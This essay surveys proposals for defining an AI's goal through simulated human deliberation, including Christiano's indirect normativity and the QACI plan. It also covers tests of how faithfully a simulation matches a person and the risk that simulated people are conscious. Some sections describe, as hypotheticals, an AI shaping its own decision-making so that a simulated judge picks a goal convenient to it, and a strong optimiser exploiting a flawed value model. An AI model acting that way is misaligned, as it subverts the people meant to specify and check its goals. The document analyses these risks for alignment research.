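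When a reader asked what had been wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano said his main concern was that an AI might be capable enough to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. It would then be dangerous without understanding the goal meant to make it safe. He was also somewhat worried, though less so, that hypothetical people in conditions unlike anyone's real life would reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

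The newer definition relies on questions that a dangerous AI should find easy. Some are simple predictions about people, and the rest are predictions about the future that any AI would need to make to gain power. The people in the chain live in possible futures of the real world, with an AI protecting them while they think. Ideally, they couldn't tell that their future isn't the one that actually happens. They could still choose to hand some questions to a simulation.

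The same reader thought the chain might lead to a strange and improbable future, which the AI would be bad at predicting. Christiano replied that he wants the people in it to be very similar to those who will really exist. The reader also asked why someone at the end of the chain, busy with their own life, would have an opinion about what an AI should do today. Christiano would ask them only what they want to happen next in their own world. If the AI can't provide that, perhaps because it failed to gather resources or protect people earlier, that future counts as bad and the AI chooses a different course now.

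This works less well if the later people realise that something went wrong in their past. They might not report it, because the AI would then bring about a different future in which they wouldn't exist. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this. Many of us exist only because some war or famine brought our grandparents together, and we might also hesitate to undo it if we could.

### Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval

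Leake's version, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), returns to an exact mathematical goal but has the simulated person deliberate for short periods in a real environment instead of centuries in a virtual one. Orthogonal, the research organisation behind it, considers QACI its best candidate for a goal that would lead to good worlds. The rest of its plan is to design an AI that can pursue such a goal.

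*formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson) defines the procedure in full. Suppose Fred reads a question in a file on a real computer and saves a file with his answer a week later. The goal depends on what he would have written if the question file had contained something else of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score an AI's possible actions. Fred would answer that request with a mathematical function that scores each action from 0 to 1, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

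A week isn't long enough to settle ethics, but Fred's answer can refer to the procedure itself. He could write an expression that sends his notes to another hypothetical Fred, who would start his own week by reading them and could then pass on his own work. This is one way to build a long reflection from short intervals. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists several posts on QACI as a way to implement long reflection or coherent extrapolated volition.

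No Fred has to live for centuries, and each starts with the real Fred's memories and surroundings. But the Freds can share only what fits in the notes. One Fred can explain an argument about hatred to the next, but he can't pass on the experience of living without hatred for ten years.

The AI in this plan acts only once. Its action might be a command for a computer to run, and Leake expects the command to build and launch a better AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano leaves open whether scoring actions in this way would be a satisfactory substitute for scoring outcomes.

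One reader objected that the AI would probably have to be far more intelligent than people before the plan worked at all. The reader would prefer a method that starts to work with weak systems, so that developers can gradually make them more capable. The objection seems serious, because nobody could find the plan's mistakes while they were still harmless.

### Whether the simplest program is the person

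*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already pointed out that if the universe has a short description, the simplest program that matches Fred's behaviour may be one that calculates the whole universe and then locates Fred in it. Describing his brain directly would take an enormous amount of data, while the laws of physics plus directions to his brain might take much less. The universe program would reproduce everything in the record, but it wouldn't isolate Fred from his surroundings, and it would have no obvious place to insert a new question or a virtual environment.

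A calculated universe might also contain other beings. Beings with far more computing power than Fred could predict the experiment, and if they controlled his surroundings, they could change its results without his noticing. For example, a civilisation could simulate Fred's room, return his true answers while the recording lasts, and substitute its own once the answers start to determine what a powerful AI will do. A program describing this civilisation would match the record perfectly.

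Everitt and colleagues mention Christiano's later argument that a standard mathematical method of favouring simple explanations is "malign" for this sort of reason. They are unsure whether the problem would affect any practical system, but compare it to aggressive memes, which do interfere with human reasoning.

Christiano was less concerned about ordinary errors in the model. Some readers worried that minds are too fragile to specify, because a small error would ruin them. In the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, named after readers' nickname for his proposal, he replied that fragility makes the job easier, since a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observers can reject it. He also thought that the closed room had never really been necessary. The fragility argument is a good answer for errors that show up in the record, but it doesn't help with the civilisation that waits,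 or with a model that goes wrong only in an environment where nobody has observed Fred.

QACI starts from the universe and adds the missing place to put a new question. Leake and Persson's mathematics covers all the universes that a certain kind of computer could calculate, gives more weight to simple ones, and searches them for large amounts of identifying data and then for the question file. A pair of programs then replaces the question. One separates the file's contents from everything else in the world, and the other puts the world back together with different contents. Pairs get more weight if they are short and fast, and if the world they produce has a past as similar as possible to the real one's.

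It also guards against impostors. When several moments in a universe's history contain a matching file, the search picks the closest in time, so that nobody can take Fred's place by making a copy later. Fred's answer must also carry a signature that takes a lot of computing to produce. This presumably makes it harder for another file to pass as the answer, though one reader could see no purpose in it. Leake and Persson still have no formal way to check that the search programs or the AI aren't producing signatures themselves. An emulation built from a scan seems safer in this respect, because its builders know which brain the data came from.

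### When the AI can influence its own judge

Even a faithful copy of Fred might give an answer that suits the AI. Suppose he wants to choose a goal that the AI will handle well, so he uses his powerful computer to predict what it would do with each candidate. The AI can reason about Fred, so it knows he is doing this and has a reason to become the kind of AI that behaves terribly with every goal except a very easy one. Fred would see this in his predictions and choose the easy goal. The AI's way of making decisions would then have affected his answer, although the two never communicate and Fred may not exist.

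The reader who raised this problem came to see it as a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong discussion, concerns an objection that its author kept secret and that may be related. One participant said that anyone who understood Christiano's idea and "basilisks" could work out the objection in about five minutes. A basilisk here is an idea dangerous to think about, usually because it involves a future AI that threatens people who do. Another participant agreed that the objection was a weakness of the approach.

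The usual reply is to prevent the simulated person from learning anything about the AI. Leake wants the program that defines the goal to ignore all input, so that its result is already determined and the AI cannot steer it. But Fred could still work out what such an AI would do. A defender of Christiano's approach compared this to running any other unsafe AI inside the simulation, which Fred should already know to avoid.

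This reply seems right as long as Fred understands the danger. But he also has a good reason to take the risk, because it is hard to write instructions for an AI without thinking about what it will do with them. Others expected the simulated people to start reasoning about the AI once they knew enough theory to do so safely. They might, but the builders could not intervene if Fred became confident too early.

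### Value judgements in the set-up

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the construction only looks neutral. Its author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, and other people prefer other surroundings, so designing the environment means deciding which conditions produce good moral thinking. Asking for a utility function also favours consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their outcomes. The author is somewhat sympathetic to consequentialism but suspects that people choose it here because it is the easiest ethical theory to program.

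The length of the simulation is also a moral choice. If Fred would be an egoist after 50 years of thinking and an altruist after 150, builders who stop at 50 have chosen egoism, even if unintentionally. People have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about how many years Fred should think.

The builders could leave these choices to Fred, who could redesign his surroundings and decide when he had finished. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because his first environment influences which one he would choose next. They could also wait until his views stop changing. The blog post's author thinks nearly everybody might find the best values given enough time, but isn't confident enough to bet the future on it. If Fred settled on values that were even slightly wrong, an AI that pursued them to the extreme could produce a very different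 world from the one he should have wanted.

The author would rather extrapolate many people than trust one philosopher, but extrapolating many people also requires decisions about conditions and duration, as does every other method of idealising values. One of Ku's readers preferred Christiano's construction to hers because it depends less on a particular theory of ethics. The need to decide on conditions and duration is a strong objection to any claim that the procedure is value-free. Otherwise, the important question is how much the answer changes with the set-up, which the builders could estimate by trying several environments and durations.

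### How a deliberator can go wrong

Nobody has ever lived for 200 years, alone or with others, and a simulated person who did might run out of ideas, go mad, or become someone whose opinions the original would have no reason to accept. One reader wondered whether a person below some minimum level of intelligence would make no progress, however much time they had.

Another critic went further, arguing that the output of an ideal deliberation can't be what "human values" means. People can already describe ways such a deliberation could fail, such as runaway social pressure or a terrible world that looks attractive to whoever is judging it. If they would call those results wrong, they must be judging them by some other standard. The critic would rather understand values well enough to check automatically whether a deliberation had failed.

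A defender replied that the deliberation should continue until it has probably converged, since this doesn't require any knowledge of how values work. But an obsession is also stable, so if Fred spent his last century certain that nothing mattered, he would easily pass the convergence test.

Another commenter asked why it should be a fatal flaw if some simulated people never worked out what they ought to want, since many living people never do. The answer was that living people don't control the resources of entire stars. With that much power, a confused person could do terrible things or waste almost everything the future might have contained.

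### Illustration: a small risk every year

Suppose each year carries an independent 1% chance that the simulated person's values drift beyond recovery. The chance that this doesn't happen in 200 years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The table shows how this chance changes with the annual risk and the duration. All the risks are invented, because nobody has data on them.

| Risk of irrecoverable drift each year | Still sound after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
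|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

The risks probably wouldn't be independent in reality. They might be highest in the first few years, before the person had adapted, or rise later as their last ties to ordinary life weakened.

Running the simulation many times would help only in some cases. Out of 100 runs with a 1% annual risk of going wrong, about 13 would stay sound. If those 13 agreed and the other 87 had drifted in different directions, the builders could probably identify the sound ones. But if most people who spend a century alone with a computer go wrong in the same way, the largest group would be wrong, and more runs would make the builders more confident in the wrong answer. A hundred runs would also cost a hundred times as much and multiply any harm to the simulated people.

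QACI avoids some kinds of drift because every Fred starts fresh, so boredom and isolation don't build up, but mistakes in the notes still can. Two hundred years of one-week intervals would involve about 10,400 handovers. For a 90% chance that none of them introduced a fatal mistake, the risk at each handover would have to be about one in 100,000. A later Fred might catch an earlier one's mistake, which would allow a higher risk per handover, but he would be relying on the same notes.

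### Choosing an especially moral person

Because so much depends on one mind, designers may want to choose a very good one. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues for emulating people who are particularly intelligent and ethical. Eth wants them to design safe AI, whereas the simulated person here would spend centuries defining its goal, but most of the argument applies to both tasks.

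An emulation of a compassionate person would be compassionate without anyone having to define compassion. Eth expects it to tolerate small errors, since brains do. Psychologists and psychiatrists know something about detecting antisocial tendencies in people, whereas nobody has comparable experience with an AI built from scratch. Even a bad emulation might not be catastrophic at first, since the world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none of them has taken it over. This is less reassuring if the emulation's opinions are about to become the goal of a much more powerful system.

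Eth is fairly optimistic about whom society would choose to emulate. More people would want to emulate someone better than themselves than someone worse, and the first candidates would probably attract a lot of public debate. A well-coordinated group from several cultures might even come to approximate coherent extrapolated volition. But Eth notes that if emulations became a cheap source of labour, as the economist Robin Hanson has predicted, firms would copy the most profitable workers instead of the kindest. A public body choosing a single deliberator would not face that pressure.

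Agreeing to choose somebody good is much easier than agreeing on who is good. *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, argues that emulations would not be aligned with humanity or with one another, because humans are not aligned with one another. Of two equally kind and honest people, one might conclude that humanity should stop eating animals and the other that it should spread a religion.

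The other main objection is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worry that an emulation might not stay as moral as its original. People behave well partly because their friends would object if they didn't, and because they have to live with the people their decisions affect. Neither reason applies to a simulated person who is alone with a vast computer and whose conclusions will determine the future. Even people who have behaved well all their lives may never have been in that situation.

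Eth recognises that emulations could modify themselves much more easily than living people can, and that each change would risk altering their values. Eth expects them to avoid changes that would turn them into people they don't want to be. Such caution would probably prevent a sudden transformation, but it protects less well against a long series of small changes, each of which looks fine to the person the last one produced.

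*Alignment as uploading with more steps* is more hopeful. It argues that an emulation could stay almost perfectly aligned with its original, and could even act entirely on the original's wishes from before the scan. Torture could probably turn nearly any emulation against its original, but the author thinks such cases could be very rare. Some people's emulations would be sentimental enough about their original to serve it faithfully in almost all circumstances. This loyalty may be more useful for value prediction than unusual virtue, because a loyal emulation would try to report what the original wants even after its own opinions had changed.

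Other defenders of brain-like AI reply that it will probably be hard to prove anything about how any advanced AI will behave, so an emulation may be no worse than the alternatives. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether mathematical guarantees will ever justify more trust than a brain emulation would. Even so, if people choose a deliberator for that person's current character, a short deliberation seems safer than a long one, because the character has less time to change.

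## Testing whether the simulation matches the person

Choosing an admirable person to simulate is of little use if the simulation doesn't match that person. Builders can check the match with increasingly difficult tests, having the simulation predict answers that the person has already given but the model has never seen, then answers to unfamiliar kinds of question, then how the person's views change after hearing an argument. Predictions of idealised values are the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the right answers.

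### Answers the model has not seen

A perfect score on held-back answers is too much to expect, since people don't always repeat their own answers. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves on retest

Suppose the simulated Fred gives the same answer as Fred to 68% of questions, and Fred repeats 80% of his own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first number by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. The well-known 85% figure from Park and colleagues comes from similar numbers. Their first simulations matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own.

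It would be easy to conclude that the simulation knows 85% of what there is to know about Fred. But suppose a program that knows nothing about him gives the population's most common answer to every question, and is right 60% of the time. It scores 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that program and Fred's own consistency the simulation closes:

(0.68 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40

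Some of this 40% may come from knowing what sort of person Fred is. To measure how much comes from knowing Fred himself, the builders should compare the simulation with one that uses the same language model but has only his age, sex, race and politics. Any advantage must come from the extra information about him. They could also compare the simulated Fred's answers with those of another man who shares those details. If the answers match that man's as well as they match Fred's, the builders have simulated the group rather than Fred.

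*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research proposal on AI copies of personalities, points out that the 85% figure covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. It doesn't show whether Fred's friends could tell him from the simulation in conversation, or whether the match would last.

### How consistent people are

Moral questions complicate the retest figure because people change their answers to some of them quite often. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants to judge the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart, using dilemmas in which sacrificing some people would save others. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) report in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that between 8% and 20% of participants switched between approving of the sacrifice and rejecting it.

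Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 82 participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more. Participants don't seem to have changed their answers by selecting the wrong patient by accident, because they had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. Participants were less consistent on the pairs they found difficult.

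These results show that normalised accuracy can exceed 1. If someone randomly departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, their answers on two occasions will agree 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. A model that always predicted their usual choice would be right 86% of the time and score 0.86/0.76 = 1.13. So a model could score exactly 1 and still make mistakes of its own. The builders would do better to ask Fred each hard question several times and check whether the simulated Fred's answers vary on the same questions.

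*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger kidney study, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and these models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Models' error rates were 5% to 16% higher for the people who changed most than for stable participants.

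Keswani and colleagues think that when a person's answer changes, an AI should follow the change if it came from reflection and ignore it if it came from tiredness. This is sensible, but the person's choices alone often don't show why the answer changed. Some participants considered fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have decided that the other features were morally irrelevant, or they may have got bored after reading about hundreds of imaginary patients.

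### Rare questions with high stakes

Holding back answers at random is an easy test, because a simulation can often infer one answer from a similar one. The builders can make the test harder by holding back whole topics or inventing new ones, as Peng and colleagues did when they found that digital twins tracked individuals poorly. Even a wide-ranging test can mislead the builders if they look only at the average score.

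Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, ten of them about life and death. A simulation that gets 95% of the ordinary questions right but only two of the life-and-death questions would still score 94%. To be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of life-and-death questions wrong, the builders would need to see it answer about 300 of them without a mistake. The test therefore has to be strictest on the questions where people's answers are least reliable. A perfect model of Fred's usual views would probably fail the 300-question test, because Fred himself would give an unusual answer to some of the questions.

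Population averages can mislead in a similar way. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave 640 simulated Koreans questions from national surveys. Asked whether to protect the environment mainly through penalties or through voluntary efforts, 43% of the simulated people and 54% of the real ones chose penalties, the closest match of the eight questions. But among those aged 60 and over, the figures were 32% and 53%. When the researchers compared pairs of demographic groups on this question, the simulation correctly identified which group more often chose penalties in only 10 of 22 cases.

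Small errors become more serious when a powerful AI acts on the model. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who transfer ten of the hundreds of drives in human psychology to an AI. If liberty isn't one of the ten, the AI might keep people safe by taking their liberty away. As an illustration, suppose a policy that provides *s* units of protection reduces people's liberty by *s*²/100 units, and people value a unit of each equally. The policy's true value is then *s* − *s*²/100, but its value under a model that leaves out liberty is *s*.

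| Units of protection | Value according to the model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | −200 |

If everyday policies provide no more than 10 units of protection, the model will pass every test the builders think of. It ranks policies correctly even up to 50 units. A weak AI that could provide only 10 units would do nearly what people want, but a stronger one with the same model would provide 200. The formula is invented, but the problem is general. An option can get a high estimate because it is good or because the model overrates it, and an AI that searches more options will find more of the overrated ones.

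### Testing an emulated brain

Builders of a whole-brain emulation can test its internal workings as well as its answers, and Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a set of tests for this in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They distinguish errors in the calculation from errors in the model itself. Engineers can find calculation errors by rerunning the same model more precisely, but finding errors in the model requires comparing it with the real brain or person. The table gives examples of tests and the faults each might reveal.

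| Test | What the builders compare | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning with shorter time steps or more precise numbers | Two versions of the emulation | Neurons that fire in unison only because the time steps are too long |
| Network activity | Firing rates, timing and responses to stimuli | Groups of neurons that are too active or respond wrongly |
| Standard psychological tests | Memory, attention, planning and language | Loss of a general ability |
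| Personal tests | Particular memories and professional skills | Missing connections that have erased part of the person's past |
| Social tests | Understanding of other people and willingness to help them | Changes in how the person treats others |

An emulation should match the person rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards that include a minimum set of standardised tests, but they don't specify the tests or the pass marks. Psychologists have used many of the behavioural tests for decades, but nobody knows which are necessary for an emulation, which overlap or what score is good enough. Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient.

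The tests in the last two rows are the most relevant to predicting values, but they don't directly test whether the emulated Fred would forgive Steve. Fred would also have to take every test, including several rounds of moral questions, before he died and technicians scanned his brain.

Linssen and Koene expect people's personality, needs and goals to change simply because they no longer have their bodies. They suggest testing an emulation immediately after its creation, before such changes confuse the comparison. This makes sense for finding copying errors. But for predicting values, later changes in what the emulation wants are among the most important things to detect, so the builders would have to test it again.

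### Changes of mind

To test predictions of how opinions change, researchers need data from real people who have reconsidered their views. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are a good source. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give them information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the goal as finding out what the public would think if it could consider an issue more deeply. The second survey therefore measures a modest approximation of idealised opinion.

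Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. For each of six language models, they created 498 agents using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who favoured finishing the reactors, excluding anyone who didn't choose a side.

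| Stage | Real panel | Six simulated panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After receiving information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

A prediction that repeated the real panel's first result would have missed its last result by 2 points, while the simulations missed it by 10 to 29 points. When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended finishing the reactors, but having this information didn't help their agents reach the same conclusion.

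The agents had a harder task than a well-informed simulation would, because they had only five facts about each respondent, and the real session lasted three days and included experts who answered questions. Some people may also have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the total stable. The organisers haven't released individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers couldn't check whether the agents that changed sides matched the people who did.

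Another of Jang's experiments, in which agents debated environmental and family policy, gives a better idea of what went wrong. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. But when the researchers reran the debates and let each agent see only its own earlier remarks, the groups ended up with nearly the same positions on average for five of the six models. A thoughtful-sounding transcript is therefore weak evidence that an argument changed anyone's mind. To test a simulated Fred, the builders should give him and the real Fred the same arguments in the same order, and also check how much each changes his mind without hearing any.

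### The missing error signal

If a simulation predicts that Fred will ask for box A and he asks for box B, the builders learn that something is wrong. They have no such check on his idealised values, because nobody can ask Fred what he would think after fifty more years of study, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can say what they think when it ends a few days later. A method that extracts the wrong idealised values can still predict his behaviour equally well. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which Fred pursues the opposite of what he wants, would pass every behavioural test.

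Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. The programmers could still call this "extrapolating volition", and it would produce an answer. He hopes that a well-designed AI would fail visibly, for instance by finding that it can't predict human moral judgements or that its extrapolations vary too much. These would be useful warnings, but neither would appear if the AI predicted Fred's present judgements well and was confidently wrong about where they would lead.

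Some critics conclude that researchers would have to get the whole theory right at the first attempt, whereas people who only predict short-term behaviour can correct their mistakes as they go. Defenders reply that a few simple tests can be strong evidence for a theory if there are already good reasons to believe it. For example, Yudkowsky's Fred has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, but he surely wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, so a method that predicted he would must be wrong. Tests like this would catch the worst failures, but the kidney studies suggest that a method's success on easy cases is weak evidence that it will succeed on hard ones.

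The builders could also practise on past data, for example by using only what Fred said in 2000 to predict his opinions in 2025. This would show how wrong their predictions were about how he changed, but not whether he changed for the better. If a painful divorce had made Fred more cynical, a good method of idealisation might rightly produce opinions that differ from his.

### Several models that must agree

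One proposed remedy is to build several models independently and let the AI act only where they agree. Suppose three models each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three are wrong 10% of the time, so their agreement is no more reliable than a single model's answer.

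In the reactor experiment, the six models came from four developers, but every simulated panel ended with a majority against finishing the reactors, while the real panel had a clear majority in favour. Models of different kinds, such as an emulation and a cognitive model, would probably share fewer mistakes than six language models that had learned from similar text. They would still share a mistake if their builders made the same wrong assumption about what counts as a person's real values.

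Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one model is wrong. The AI could then leave the question open, as Yudkowsky already wants it to do when spread or muddle is too great. Comparing models therefore seems worth doing even if agreement proves little.

### Review by the real person

If Fred is alive, he can say whether the prediction is right. This works well at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance. Fred will readily agree that he wants box B once he sees where the diamond is, and the transplant surgeon can judge the next morning whether a model's correction makes sense. For hard cases, it would be better to ask on several days, since a reviewer's answers vary too.

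At a medium distance, whoever taught Fred enough to follow the prediction might also change his values, so his agreement would partly result from the process he was supposed to be checking. At a long distance, he couldn't review the prediction at all.

Yudkowsky thinks that when one person is helping another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are too inclined to interfere in one another's lives. He doesn't extend this rule to a very powerful AI. If Fred angrily ordered a genie to stop warning him and grant a fatal wish, Yudkowsky would consider whoever gave Fred the genie little better than a murderer. He may be right about the fatal wish, but an AI that could overrule Fred whenever it predicted he would regret a choice would remove the best check on its predictions.

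### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" review the outcome of extrapolating all humanity's values before the AI brings it about. The judge would be tolerant and broad-minded, and would return a single bit to approve or reject the whole outcome. This limit presumably makes it harder for the judge to shape the future to their own taste, a kind of meddling that worries Yudkowsky. He imagines terrorists who build the AI and then discover that everyone will end up an atheist, and he would want them to have strong safeguards against tampering with the result.

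But Yudkowsky is unsure whether people in the past should be able to veto the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks any good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us, so the judge's horror would not be conclusive evidence of a mistake. In one of his examples, the AI has let infants develop into minds that never become human. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads wise philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote ten such questions, he wouldn't answer them all correctly.

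He leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary. His general rule is not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do, so the programmers might rely on the AI's own checks if these were clearly better than theirs. But to establish that, they would need test cases with known answers, which they don't have for idealised values.

A Last Judge still seems worth having. Almost anyone would reject a solar system full of tiny smiley faces, and wrongly rejecting a good outcome may only cause a delay, while wrongly approving a bad one could be permanent. But the protection weakens if the programmers can keep submitting proposals. If the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly approving any bad proposal, the chance of approving at least one of 20 different bad proposals is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The programmers would therefore need to find out what was wrong with each rejected proposal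 before submitting another, and a yes-or-no verdict would give them very little information about that.

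## Whether simulated people would have moral status

To test a simulation of Fred, its builders would run it many times, show it upsetting arguments and reset it after each trial. This would harm nobody if the simulation is only a forecast of Fred's answers, but if it is conscious, they would be doing this to someone who would probably object.

### How a prediction could become a person

A more accurate model usually needs more detail. Yudkowsky's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only its approximate shape, its mass and the power of its engines. A model good enough for engineers also calculates how air flows over the wings, and the more it can predict, the more its calculations resemble a detailed simulation of a flight. Such a simulation doesn't make anything fly, but a detailed simulation of a mind might actually think, because thinking may consist only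 of the right calculations.

Yudkowsky argues in *Nonperson Predicates* that an AI trying to predict everything he says would have to predict his answer when someone asks whether he is conscious. The most accurate model might answer that it is Eliezer Yudkowsky and seems to have experiences, for much the same reasons he would. He thinks such a model could well be a person, and that a powerful AI trying to predict people as accurately as possible would probably create one without anyone intending it. This could also happen early in an AI's development, since nobody knows whether a mind must be as complex as a human's to be conscious.

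Bostrom calls moral harm inside a computation "mind crime". An AI could commit it without acting in the outside world. *Mindcrime*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that this harm doesn't require an exact copy of anyone. A simulated Fred with the wrong memories and the wrong feelings about Steve would be a poor guide to Fred's values, but he could still be a person. So an emulation that fails every test of fidelity might still be able to suffer, perhaps more than an accurate one.

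An efficient AI might reason about many possible Freds at once, storing probabilities instead of exact settings, and never simulate one particular Fred. That might prevent the model from being conscious, but Arbital warns that the rest of the calculation could still resemble a mind closely enough to be conscious. The problem could arise even in dull tasks, since following the instructions for a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

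The number of simulated people could also exceed the number of living ones. Evans and colleagues' program inferred what Alice wanted from her route by comparing many possible Alices and giving little weight to those who didn't fit. Each possible Alice was only a few numbers. If an AI did the same with detailed models, discarding a hypothesis might kill a person. An AI that considered 1,000 hypotheses about each of eight billion people would create eight trillion models. Arbital concludes that the harm could be far worse than any atrocity in history, though not as bad as losing humanity's whole future.

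Numbers this large are feasible only if each model needs little computation. If each emulation takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, running eight trillion of them for one second would take 8 × 10³⁰ operations, about 16,000 times as many as the largest AI training runs of 2025. An AI would need far more computing power than exists today, unless much simpler models can be conscious.

### A test for what is not a person

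Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI applies to a program before running it. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and the AI runs only the programs that get the first result. The test may return "don't know" for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. In theory, this requires only part of an explanation of consciousness. If researchers knew one property that every conscious program must have, they could clear every program that lacks it.

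A test for whether a program is a person would be perfectly safe but useless if it always answered "don't know". To help predict values, a test has to establish that some programs complicated enough to predict people are not themselves people. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test that did more than always answer "don't know".

The test can't clear broad categories of program, even seemingly harmless ones such as models of gravity. Arbital notes that a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle act as a computer, which could run a person. A more practical difficulty is that the AI will search for the most accurate model that passes the test. If the test blocks the best models of Fred, the next best may well be a person the test failed to recognise, perhaps an ordinary simulated mind in disguised code, and this becomes more likely as the search improves.

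The test could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Butnaru, a commenter on the proposal, points out that the test must not itself involve mind crime. The obvious way to find out whether a program feels conscious is to ask it, which requires running it. More indirect analysis might also create someone by accident.

Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* argues that the ability to suffer, unlike mass, is not a well-defined property, so people partly have to choose which processes to care about. If so, two people could agree on exactly how a program works and still disagree about whether to clear it. This is a smaller problem for a nonperson predicate than for a complete theory, because a cautious test could clear only programs that hardly anyone would want to protect.

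### The ordering problem

Asking the AI to work out what a person is could lead it to simulate people. For example, if asked to predict what we would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought, it might simulate people thinking about the question for that long. We would already need to know what a person is to make the request safely. Even asking for abstract reasoning about consciousness seems risky to Yudkowsky, since the AI might examine many conscious minds along the way. If we tolerated this until the AI had designed a safer successor, a fast AI could do an enormous amount of harm in the meantime.

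One critic doubts that the problem is so circular and argues that the AI needs only a rough idea of what people would object to, not a theory of consciousness. The AI could quickly learn that Yudkowsky would dislike a literal simulation of himself, and it could avoid borderline cases or ask about them. The critic adds that an AI powerful enough to overwhelm humanity but incapable of such reasoning would be catastrophic for other reasons.

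Yudkowsky replied that an AI could read much of what he has said and still not know how to apply it to computer programs. He suspects that learning to predict his answers well might itself involve trillions of models of him.

The critic seems right about the worst cases. An AI can learn that people object to secret brain emulations without emulating a brain, just as a child can learn not to hit people without studying pain. The reply is stronger for efficient, partly abstract models, because people have few opinions about them for an AI to learn from. An AI that used none of these models might avoid mind crime but be much worse at predicting values.

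### What theories of consciousness imply

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what its parts do and how they affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively defend a version of this view and conclude that a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious. They also think significant consciousness requires significant computation, although many theories, if taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree.

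Defenders of biological views think consciousness depends on what a system is made of. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports an argument by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If this is right, a model that tracks only when neurons fire would probably not be conscious, however well it predicted Fred. A model of the chemistry inside each neuron might be conscious, unless consciousness requires the actual chemicals.

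According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Because this depends on the hardware, the theory's leading proponents argue that ordinary computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness, whether or not it has the psychological abilities that go with it. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness. The table shows what each view seems to imply for simulated people.

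| View | Whole-brain emulation | Cognitive model | Learned imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Conscious if detailed enough | Almost certainly too simple | Depends on whether it reproduces human thinking or only the answers |
| Biological | Not conscious, unless it includes the necessary biology | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Integrated information | Barely conscious on ordinary chips, perhaps more so on others | The same | The same |

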